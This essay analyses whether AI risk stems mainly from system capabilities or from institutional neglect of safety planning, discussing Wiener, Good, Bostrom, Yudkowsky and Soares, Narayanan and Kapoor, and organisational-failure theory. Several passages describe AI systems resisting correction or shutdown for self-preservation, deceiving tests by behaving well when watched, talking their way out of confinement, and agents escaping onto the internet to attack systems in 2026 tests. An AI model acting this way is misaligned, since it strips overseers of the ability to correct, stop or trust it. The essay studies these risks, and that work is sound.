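# Institutional neglect of safety planning and AI capabilities as sources of risk

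## What the two views claim, and how two causes can be compared

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the main source of danger. The capability view holds that it is what AI systems can do, whoever builds them and however carefully, while the neglect view holds that it is organisations and researchers failing to plan for safety. Both views concern large accidents, misuse by criminals or governments, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Both also focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The two views differ over how much those companies could reduce the danger by taking more care.

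The two views differ on whether a careful company can safely build a very powerful AI system. If the risk comes from neglect, a company with enough time, money and discipline can build one and keep it under control. The capability view implies that such a company only postpones the failure, and that it is safer not to build the system, at least until somebody knows much more. Few writers hold either view in pure form, though, and the first people to state one usually stated the other as well, sometimes within a page.

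### Machines that outrun their makers

A system's capability is what it can do at its best. People feared capable machines before computers existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, starts in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler, who expected machines to become the dominant power on Earth and proposed destroying all of them. Butler knew only steam-age machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), gave the argument something like its modern form in a lecture in December 1959.

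In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and so always stays open to human correction. His counterexample was a checkers program that paused from time to time to work out which weighting of the factors it considered (pieces gained, command of the board, mobility) best matched the games it had won, then played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, although it stayed clumsy in the endgame. Wiener concluded that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

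Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build. But understanding takes time, and a fast machine may finish its task before human criticism can be of use. This argument does not depend on machines being cleverer than people. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about where his limbs are, so he falls over. An operator with a working off switch has the same problem if he cannot tell when to use it. Wiener also gave the more everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

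Wiener worried about machines' purpose as well as their speed. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to conduct a war by playing war games whose rules for winning do not quite match what the country wants. The machine might win by those rules even if the country did not survive. He did not expect obedience to solve the problem, since "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

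I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, explained how the gap between machine and maker might grow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

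Most people who repeat that last sentence leave out its condition. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good required the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, put the sentence on a slide for a 2013 conference panel, *The Future of AI*, and ended it at "make". With the condition restored, Good seems more worried and his claim seems odder, because he expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. He opened the chapter with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so he was not warning people against building one. His assistant of thirty years told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

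Later advocates of the capability view usually started from Good's scenario. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with it when explaining the aims of the Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to the problem.

The strongest version of the view that grew from these beginnings holds that a sufficiently capable system acts faster than its overseers can follow, finds routes they have not thought of, and pursues a goal that nobody knows how to write down correctly. On this view, careful builders face these problems just as careless ones do. It implies that beyond some level of capability, care no longer makes systems much safer, and that developers are heading towards that level. It does not imply that care is useless with today's systems or was useless with earlier ones.

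### The complaint that few people were preparing

Wiener closed his article with a complaint about people's conduct rather than the machines' abilities. He observed that science moves on a scale of decades and that the individual scientist sees only a small part of where it leads. Even someone who believes that any knowledge is better than none, he argued, has no right to the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better.

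In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a capable system from causing harm, such as limiting who may use it, isolating it from other computers, monitoring it, or training it to refuse certain requests.

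Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, gave the complaint its best-known wording: what if we succeed? The question was the subtitle of his 2013 slides. In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) remarks that the AI literature seldom considers it, because researchers concentrate on succeeding and give little thought to what would follow. Turing had considered it as early as 1951 and concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

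The complaint reached a wide public in 2014, when Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in The Independent under the headline question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on. Yet the world was treating AI in more or less that way, they argued, with "little serious research" on the risks outside a handful of non-profit institutes.

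The four scientists' report of little serious work outside a few institutes is testimony rather than a measurement of neglect, since they offered no count of papers, people or money. They were also not disinterested. The University of Cambridge (2014) reported that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes they had listed as exceptions. They may still be right, and the testimony of four prominent scientists is worth hearing, but it is now dated. The computer scientist Yampolskiy now puts the output of AI safety research at hundreds of papers and books a year.

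The same article states the capability view plainly: the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term effect "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The article treats the two views as compatible, and in 2014 they were. When hardly anyone is working on a problem, people who think it is hard and people who think it is merely neglected will both call for more work on it. The disagreement starts to matter only after some planning has been done and people must decide whether more would help.

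Anyone who holds the neglect view today must therefore claim more than that nobody has started. In its modest form, given in AI Safety Book's *Organizational Risks*, the view is that accidents are likely where developers do not build a culture of safety, and that some of them could be catastrophic. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, and expect AI companies to drift toward failure however capable their systems become. This bolder version is strong because it needs no forecast about superhuman machines. If organisations mishandle warnings about technologies they understand fairly well, they will presumably mishandle warnings about one they understand badly. But neglect is the *main* cause only if somebody who did not neglect the problem would have had a good chance of solving it, a condition that advocates of the view state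 less often.

### Three situations that "neglect" runs together

That condition is hard to judge while one word covers three rather different situations.

In the simplest case of institutional neglect, a company builds a system without a safety plan and considers what could go wrong only after something has. This was the charge made in 2014. A company that wrote a poor plan was also neglectful if it could have written a better one with ordinary effort.

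People can also make a safety plan and fail to keep it. Suppose a frontier AI developer publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk. The framework sets a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards or stop. It also contains a pause commitment, a promise to halt training or release if those safeguards are not ready. Two years later a rival is ahead, and the company reinterprets the threshold, shortens the tests and finds reasons why the promise does not apply this time. A few near misses occur, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and the staff come to see them as proof that the safety margins were too generous. Nobody has forgotten about safety, and every form is signed. Barkett and colleagues are describing this kind of erosion when they warn that a company can complete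 every safety process and still fail.

The remaining possibility is that people planned, kept to the plan, and failed because no available plan would have worked. In 1970, Good described how a machine could get around some people's proposal to keep control of its power supply. It could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Muehlhauser also cites a 1993 argument by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release.

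The masters in Vinge's thought experiment could refuse all advice from the machine they confine, and the confinement might then hold, but they would have no reason to keep the machine. Muehlhauser's timeline includes a 1966 passage by an author named Cade that describes the same dilemma for a government. If the state restricts what its machine may know, it gets poor decisions, but if it lifts the restrictions, it has given the machine control of the country. Both thought experiments assume a machine far more capable than its keepers. They show that a plan can fail without anyone having been negligent, but not that every plan would fail.

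Yampolskiy approaches the question from the other side, observing that all research on AI safety assumes that people can solve the problem of controlling highly capable machines, though no one has proved this or even argued it rigorously. Computer scientists normally check first that a problem is not of a provably unsolvable kind. His point is fair, but the lack of a proof that the problem is solvable does not prove it unsolvable, and engineers have built many safe things without either proof. His point still counts against assuming that a failure of control must result from a lack of effort.

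Declining to build a system is also a plan, and it is nearly always available. So "no available plan would have worked" has to mean that no plan for building *and running* the system would have worked. A company that knows this and goes ahead anyway is still at fault, but its failure is the decision to build, which a larger safety department would not have fixed.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

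A model's capability also differs from its tendencies, which are what it is inclined to do across the situations it meets. For example, a model may be able to break into a computer network but almost never do so unless a user instructs it to. Tendencies can change while capability stays the same. Refusal training, for instance, leaves the skill largely in place but makes the model less ready to use it. Researchers measure both with evaluations, which are structured tests of a model, but a good score on one does not predict a good score on the other. Testers push the model to do its best when they are measuring capability, and watch what it does with some freedom of choice when they are measuring tendencies.

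The distinction matters because the capability view, taken literally, is false. An ability harms no one if neither the system nor anyone else ever uses it. Russell argues that catastrophe requires both a highly competent machine and humans who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine does not need to develop a will of its own, because people gave it the fixed objective that does the damage. This happens, he says, because nearly all AI systems follow what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A slightly wrong objective does far more damage in a powerful machine than in a weak one.

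A bad tendency in an AI system counts for the neglect view if the developer skipped training or testing that would have removed it. If nobody knows how to remove it, or how to detect it in a system capable enough to behave well during testing, it counts for the capability view, because more diligence by the developer would not have helped. Russell's position falls between the two views. He thinks failure is almost inevitable under the standard model, however hard its users try, but that a different design, in which the machine stays uncertain about what people want and defers to them, could do much better.

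### Two causes that multiply

Russell's two ingredients combine in a way that spoils the question of which one matters more. Harm requires both a dangerous ability and a failure to contain it. In the simplest model, the risk is therefore a product:

risk = (chance that the dangerous ability is present) × (chance that safeguards fail, given that it is)

To illustrate the consequence with invented numbers, suppose the chance that the ability is present is 0.1 for a weaker generation of systems and 0.5 for a stronger one. If it is present, the chance that safeguards fail is 0.02 at a careful company and 0.2 at a careless one. Harmful tendencies need no separate term, because training them out is one of the safeguards.

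| | With care (safeguards fail at 0.02) | Without care (safeguards fail at 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present at 0.1 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Ability present at 0.5 | 1% | 10% |

Between the top left corner and the bottom right, risk rises by 9.8 percentage points, from 0.2% to 10%. The company ends up in the same position, with the same risk, whether capability grows first or care is lost first, but the order changes how much of the rise is attributed to capability. If capability grows while the company is still careful, it adds 0.8 points and the later loss of care adds 9, so a historian of the company would blame neglect. If care is lost first, that adds 1.8 points and the later growth in capability adds 8, so the historian would blame capability.

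The reason is that part of the increase cannot be assigned to either cause alone. Growth in capability adds 0.8 points by itself, and loss of care adds 1.8. The other 7.2 points, nearly three quarters of the total, appear only when both changes have happened, and asking which cause produced them is like asking whether the length or the width of a field produced its area.

One can divide the risk between the two causes by averaging over the two orders, as game theorists do when they divide the gains of a joint venture. Capability then gets 4.4 points and care 5.4. Care gets the larger share only because the example varied the chance of failure by a factor of ten and the chance of the ability by a factor of five. If careful companies had failed at 0.04, both factors would have been five and the shares would have been equal. The claim that neglect accounts for 55% of the risk therefore depends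 mostly on which careful company and which careless one are compared.

In the examples so far, care reduced risk at every level of capability, and it did so by more at the higher level (9 percentage points, against 1.8 at the lower). This is the neglect view's best case, and it depends entirely on the table's unstated assumption that the careful company's safeguards hold equally well against stronger systems. If the stronger system is better at defeating safeguards, they might fail with probability 0.9 at the careful company and 1.0 at the careless one. With the chance that the system has the ability still at 0.5, the risk would be 45% for the careful company and 50% for the careless one.

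A company in that position should certainly take care, because doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. But care now removes only a tenth of the risk, whereas before it removed nine tenths. Bringing the chance of the ability back down to 0.1 would cut the careful company's risk from 45% to 9%, and no other improvement in its conduct could match that.

The dispute is therefore about how much a developer's care still affects the chance that safeguards fail when capability is high. Those who hold the neglect view expect the gap between careful and careless developers to stay wide as systems improve, while those who hold the capability view expect it to close, with safeguards almost certain to fail for both. Evidence that careful companies have had fewer accidents with weak systems is relevant to this dispute only if their advantage carries over to strong ones. A demonstration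 that a model can do something alarming is relevant only if it also shows what good safeguards would have done about it.

Real cases are more complicated than a product of two numbers. Care also affects the first factor, since a careful company may decide not to train a model. Capability may help with the second, if developers can use strong models to monitor other models. These complications make the shares even harder to assign, but they don't change the question about care at high capability.

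### Three senses of "main cause"

People who argue over the main cause are often answering different questions. One is what explains harm that has already happened. The usual test is whether the harm would have occurred without a given factor, and when neglect and capability were both necessary, both count as causes. Investigators then tend to single out whatever departed from the expected, such as a skipped test or an ignored memo, rather than the machine's power, which everybody knew about. AI Safety Book attributes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to organisational negligence, and nobody would blame rocketry itself. Studies of past accidents therefore lean towards neglect largely because of how investigators choose causes. They also cannot include systems more capable than any yet built, which are the only systems the strong capability view is about.

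A policymaker wants to know what would lower future risk most, which may not be whatever explains the last accident. In the product above, a small reduction in the chance of the ability lowers risk in proportion to how often safeguards fail, and a small improvement in safeguards lowers it in proportion to how likely the ability is. Being sure that dangerous abilities are coming whatever anyone does is therefore a strong reason to invest in safeguards, provided that they can still reduce the risk. Halving the failure rate of safeguards and halving the chance of the ability lower risk equally in the model, but one may be far cheaper, or politically possible where the other is not.

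Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done, so it does not follow simply from either view. Barkett and colleagues attribute failure to the structure of organisations and expressly not to negligence or malice, so one can hold that neglect is the main cause without blaming anyone in particular. A company may also plan very thoroughly, conclude that no safeguard is likely to hold, and train the system anyway because a rival would. In that case capability is the main danger, and the company is very much to blame.

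## Arguments that the danger lies in the systems' capabilities

Defenders of the strong capability view need a reason to expect safeguards to fail at a careful company almost as often as at a careless one. They have mostly argued for this rather than tested it, because nobody has yet built the systems it concerns. They argue that almost any goal gives a capable enough system reasons to gather resources and avoid correction, and that a system that outthinks its overseers can get past their checks. They add that the first serious failure may be irreversible, so developers would have no chance to learn from it.

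The best-known statement of the argument is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Their thesis, quoted in a Lawfare review, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", so the builder's conduct makes no difference. However, it covers only a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", a condition the title omits. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim that no present developer could build superintelligence safely, which is weaker than claiming that nobody ever could.

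### Why a harmless goal may not make a harmless machine

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) set out the standard form of the first part of the argument in two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, so a highly intelligent machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks this could be true even if there are objective moral facts, since a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to grasp them. People therefore cannot count on a very intelligent machine to become kind by itself.

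Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The first two give a machine reason to resist correction. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will stop doing so if somebody switches it off or rewrites that goal, so it has reason to prevent both even if it has no fear of death. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for such aims because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, although nobody has a drive to file one.

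Giving an agent a modest goal may not stop it from using more and more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the number again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as it has no better use for the resources.

Bostrom also lists exceptions, which people who cite him often omit. An agent that can't easily acquire resources may not find more of them worth the effort, and one with powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything within reach. An agent might also change its own goals, for instance to convince partners that it will keep its promises. The case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He concedes that nobody fully understands how the reasoning changes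 when several superintelligences must take one another into account. Today's models share the world with competing models and billions of people, so his argument supports fewer conclusions about them than about a singleton.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, also points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether this means raising the goal's probability or fitting it in some other way. The answer affects how strong the machine's reasons are. If a second data centre raises the chance of success from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, it promotes the goal in a thin sense, and even a tiny drawback could outweigh the machine's reason to build it.

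Developers matter to this argument because they choose and train the system. Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible, not how hard each is to build. On difficulty, he adds only that a machine devoted to pi would probably be easier to make than one that values human welfare. Stephen Omohundro, whose earlier work Bostrom builds on, wrote that the dangerous tendencies "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This wording is compatible with both views of the risk, since developers may not try to counteract the tendencies or may not know how.

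*Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies' methods to alchemy rather than science, and say that the companies do not understand the software they are building. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objects that the pair's book never argues for its thesis and offers only an abstract case about intelligence greater than ours. This objection is serious because the thesis is about current techniques, and a general argument about possible minds cannot show what goals a particular training method produces.

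### Checks that a cleverer system could pass

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that even a careful developer could detect a system's bad goal by testing it. The system may behave well, and so appear to have good intentions, only because good behaviour serves its goal for the time being. If a system with the goal of calculating digits of pi later expected to calculate more of them by destroying humanity than by cooperating, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

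Suppose testers think a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe system always passes their test. If an unsafe system passes only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 9%. If an unsafe system can recognise the test and passes 99 times in 100, a pass lowers that chance only to 49.7%. Repeating the test adds little, since a system that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so a careful company can run more tests than a careless one and still learn almost nothing from them.

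Staff at the companies have expressed the same worry. *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The researcher works with current models but was predicting what future ones will do.

The argument assumes that AI models will be able to deceive people by the time they can do great harm. But models have uneven skills, and one could become dangerously good at breaking into computers while still being bad at hiding what it has done. This would warn its developer of the danger, provided that somebody was looking and the company was willing to act on what they found. The argument therefore depends on how organisations behave as well as on what models can do. It also assumes that oversight requires working out what a model intends, but some safeguards do not. For example,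 a model with no connection to a bank cannot move money, even if it deceives the people overseeing it.

It is not always clear what losing control of an AI system would mean. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI loss of control* that even writers who discuss the subject at length rarely define control first. A company might be able to shut down its model tonight but go bankrupt if it did. It would still have control in the sense that it could stop the system, but it probably wouldn't do so. Its problem would be a lack of alternatives, and a model could put a company in that position without outwitting anyone.

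### Capability and granted power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the argument's step from outthinking people to overpowering them. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and compares it to electricity and the internet. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

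The central distinction in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, splits "intelligence" into capability and power. Power is roughly what a system can bring about, given its access to money, machines, networks and people who will act on its advice. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish describes a diagram in the essay that compares two causal chains from capability to loss of control. In the chain Narayanan and Kapoor reject, more capable models become more powerful more or less automatically, so people can only try to keep powerful systems under control. In the chain they propose, people can intervene between capability and power. Kapoor has since made the same point in an interview that the Carnegie Endowment summarises, saying that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the world.

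This reply makes developers' care important again, because somebody has to connect the model to the internet, give it an account and let it run unattended, and a careful company can refuse. Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists some of the controls the essay discusses, including auditing, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. If such controls hold against much more capable systems, the gap in risk between careful and careless developers stays wide, as the neglect view predicts.

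The essay does not try to refute the strong capability view directly, however. Narayanan and Kapoor offered their account as a median outcome and said they had not answered counterarguments point by point. They called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but also said they did not know what would come after the advanced AI they described. Yudkowsky and Soares write mainly about that later stage. A median forecast is also compatible with a substantial chance of disaster.

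Others argue that AI systems may take power that nobody meant to give them. In "Control Inversion", Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will give its users less power and "more and more absorb power", according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*. On this view, even if people survived, they would have disempowered themselves unintentionally.

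Power could pass to machines in two ways. A system with a little access might use it to gain more, for instance by finding a flaw in the software that confines it. Or companies might keep widening the system's access because their rivals were doing so. Only the first depends mainly on the system's ability. People who think the danger lies in institutional neglect could also argue for the second, since it doesn't require a capable system.

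In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got onto the internet during tests at OpenAI and attacked another company's systems. In response, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, before deployment. They also admit that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had underestimated how quickly abilities could grow in areas such as cybersecurity. The admission about precautions favours the neglect view, while the one about cybersecurity favours the capability view.

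They maintain that known methods would have prevented the incident, but they now describe controlling AI agents as an unsolved problem. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control did not require technical breakthroughs. In 2026 they call for research into better methods, and expect people to keep control of more capable agents only if enough is invested in doing so. They present their framework as largely intact, and it may be on AI's economic effects, but on safety the change seems to me larger than they suggest.

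The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a similar distinction but is far less confident. Responding to a report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, he wrote that "powerful" is vague and that the important questions are whether people can control the models and whether the models can roam the internet freely. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) thinks that the models can do so and that nobody can control them. He proposes that companies withdraw agents with internet access from the market until the companies have adequate safety solutions.

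Marcus also says that the models lack the common sense to refrain from harm, so the danger comes partly from too little ability. A model with better judgement might then be safer, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a more capable system to be more dangerous. Marcus's remedy of taking a product off the market also does nothing about a model that the company is still testing in-house, and Kapoor and Narayanan had just conceded that they had overlooked danger there.

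### Failures that nobody can undo

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but people might be unable to correct some failures even if they understood exactly what had gone wrong. Bostrom considers one such case, in which an agent becomes the first superintelligence and so gains a decisive advantage, enough to shape the future according to its own preferences.

This would make safety very hard to demonstrate. Suppose that each new superhuman system carries an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure. The chance of getting through 100 systems without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To keep the total risk over those 100 systems at 5%, developers would have to reduce the risk of each one to about 0.05%. To be 95% confident from the record alone that they had done so, they would need nearly 6,000 systems in a row without such a failure.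 They would therefore have to establish the risk in advance from a theory of how the systems work, and the comparison with alchemy implies that they have no such theory.

Developers can learn from smaller failures if these come before a large one and resemble it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both conditions to hold. In *At a glance*, they list the position that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They regard the 2026 incidents as support for this "continuity hypothesis", since the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

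I would put limited weight on that evidence because it comes only from agents that somebody noticed, and would miss any that concealed their actions well. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's incident, other developers looked for similar ones and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The incidents show that some warnings arrive early, but not that every important failure will give one. A warning is also useful only to a company that acts on it.

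Another objection is that control may not be lost in a single fatal event. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods to AI, describes loss of control as "less of a single decisive moment and more of an unfolding process". A gradual process would give people many chances to step in, but it can still be irreversible. In Aguirre's scenario, people give up power slowly, and each year could make the process harder to reverse.

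Narayanan also told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that the effects of rising AI capability, good or bad, will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks. He said this holds especially for anyone who wants to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful out of it. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic system has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal using AI would do neither. Kapoor and Narayanan now single out attacks on computer systems as an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out autonomously.

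### Whether "there is no plan" means neglect or impossibility

Zvi Mowshowitz's late-2026 newsletter *AI #195* includes the heading "There Is No Plan", and he invites any AI company with a better plan to tell him about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, he thinks that better guardrails, more alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals people intend), bold economic policy and some luck could be enough. The article argues that his proposals are too small for the dangers he describes. The measures are promising, but no one has yet shown that together they make a workable plan.

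Mowshowitz's heading could be a charge of neglect, or it could mean that nobody could write a workable plan however hard they tried. Yudkowsky and Soares have moved from the first position to the second. *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes them recalling that MIRI first said shaping a superintelligence might be technically difficult and that somebody should start work right away. They now say that no developer using present methods can do it. Their years of work on the problem are a reason to take this judgment seriously, though their lack of success may reflect their own approach.

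Several observations would help to separate the two readings:

- Independent teams could attack the plans of several developers. If the plans that took more work survive longer, effort is what is missing. If they all break at the same point, however much work went into them, the obstacle probably lies in the problem.
- Researchers could keep a developer's precautions fixed and try them against increasingly capable models. Neglect alone would not make a good safeguard wear out as the models improve.
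- A company could give its safety staff a year without having to keep up with new models. If a sound plan appeared, lack of time had been the trouble.
- A company that can list the missing work and put a price on it is describing neglect. One that cannot say what it would buy with more money is describing something else.

A third possibility is that the science behind safety planning is immature. Alchemists could not have turned lead into gold with the methods they had, however diligently they worked, but some alchemists' careful weighing and recording helped to produce chemistry. Safety planning could likewise be useless for its immediate purpose but necessary for developing whatever replaces it. If so, a developer should continue the research but not build the AI system.

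### When one careless or hostile holder is enough

A second argument for the capability view does not assume that machines have goals of their own. Once a dangerous ability has spread widely, one careless or hostile user can cause a disaster, whatever everyone else does. This argument appeals even to people who dismiss the idea of rebellious machines. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers are sceptical of AI doom and disclaim any special knowledge of the field, accepts that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

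If each of N holders of a system has an independent chance q of causing a disaster with it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 0.1%, this is about 0.5% for five holders and 63% for a thousand. Making every holder ten times as careful lowers the thousand-holder figure to 9.5%, but it returns to 63% if the number of holders then grows to ten thousand. Perfect safeguards at the company that first built the system would make almost no difference to that total.

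Some of the conditions this argument depends on already exist. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant to operate in unconstrained environments. These facts show that abilities spread and that at least one harmful use is feasible, but they do not give a value for q.

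However, whether the ability spreads depends on organisations. It spreads only if a developer publishes the model, fails to stop thieves from copying it, or faces a competitor who can soon build an equivalent. Care therefore matters a great deal before the ability spreads, but much less afterwards. Developers' conduct is closest to irrelevant when many of them can reach the same ability independently, because then no single company can prevent the spread.

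Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In "AI safety is not a model property", they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. But they conclude that society should strengthen the targets of misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes resilience its main approach to catastrophic risk, and Velikov summarises its warning that trying to stop the spread of AI would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In the formula, better defences lower q for every holder, including hostile ones, which no developer's training programme can do.

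Whether defenders can keep up is uncertain and may depend on the danger. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to reach people. Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. They think people should act urgently, before they can be certain.

### What argument can settle without data

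Reasoning alone, without experiments, can show that some reassuring conclusions do not follow. If Bostrom is right, a developer cannot conclude that a system is benign because it is intelligent, or that it is harmless because its goal is harmless. The testing example supports the similar point that good behaviour proves little when a bad system would behave the same way.

The claim that everyone will die depends on five empirical questions: what goals current training methods produce, whether deception develops before dangerous skills, how much access developers give their systems, whether small failures precede large ones, and whether safeguards can improve as fast as the models do. Developers' choices affect the answers to all five.

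It is hard to be nearly certain of the conclusion on premises like these. If each of the five unfavourable answers has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the premises are not independent and that many other routes lead to the same outcome. They may be right, but these are further empirical claims. Narayanan and Kapoor consider all such probabilities too unreliable to inform policy, which would rule out relying on confident estimates near zero as well as those near 100%.

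Argument also cannot establish how capable systems must be before care stops helping. If that level is far beyond anything developers will build in the next ten years, neglect could be the main danger during that time, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what happens once systems reach it.

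## Theories and histories of organisational failure

Most of the evidence for the neglect view comes from other industries. Sociologists and engineers have studied accidents in reactors, spacecraft and aircraft for half a century, and have often found that somebody in the organisation knew of the hazard beforehand. They disagree about why that knowledge did not prevent the accident. They also disagree about whether better organisation can make a dangerous technology safe, or some will fail however well people run them.

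### How organisations lose sight of a hazard

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner traced large accidents to what he called failures of foresight. In Barkett and colleagues' summary of his argument, people routinely overlook early warnings because of shared beliefs about which hazards exist and how to avoid them. They mistake signals that do not fit those beliefs for noise. Such signals can build up for years while a disaster "incubates", in Turner's term, and anyone who understood them during that time could still prevent the disaster.

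Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, explained how people can examine a warning closely and still stop treating it as one. She called this the normalisation of deviance, an idea she developed from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the pattern she described, a part behaves in a way its design does not allow, engineers look into it and judge the risk acceptable for now, and the next flight returns safely. The engineers then compare the next anomaly with the one they accepted rather than with the original design, so a slightly worse one also seems acceptable. After enough rounds, they may tolerate something they would have rejected at the start.

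Vaughan contrasted this account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule after judging that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. She found that the people who approved the *Challenger* launch were competent and believed it was safe. She also described structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the reporting hierarchy keep safety information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it.

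The safety researcher Sidney Dekker described how an organisation under competitive pressure gradually drifts towards the limit of safe operation. It makes many small adaptations, none large enough to alarm others in the organisation, and each makes the next easier to justify.

Vaughan and Dekker described people who had safety rules and gradually stopped following them, which is a different problem from having no plan. If they are right, hiring more safety staff may not help much when the new staff report to the same managers and look at the same reassuring record.

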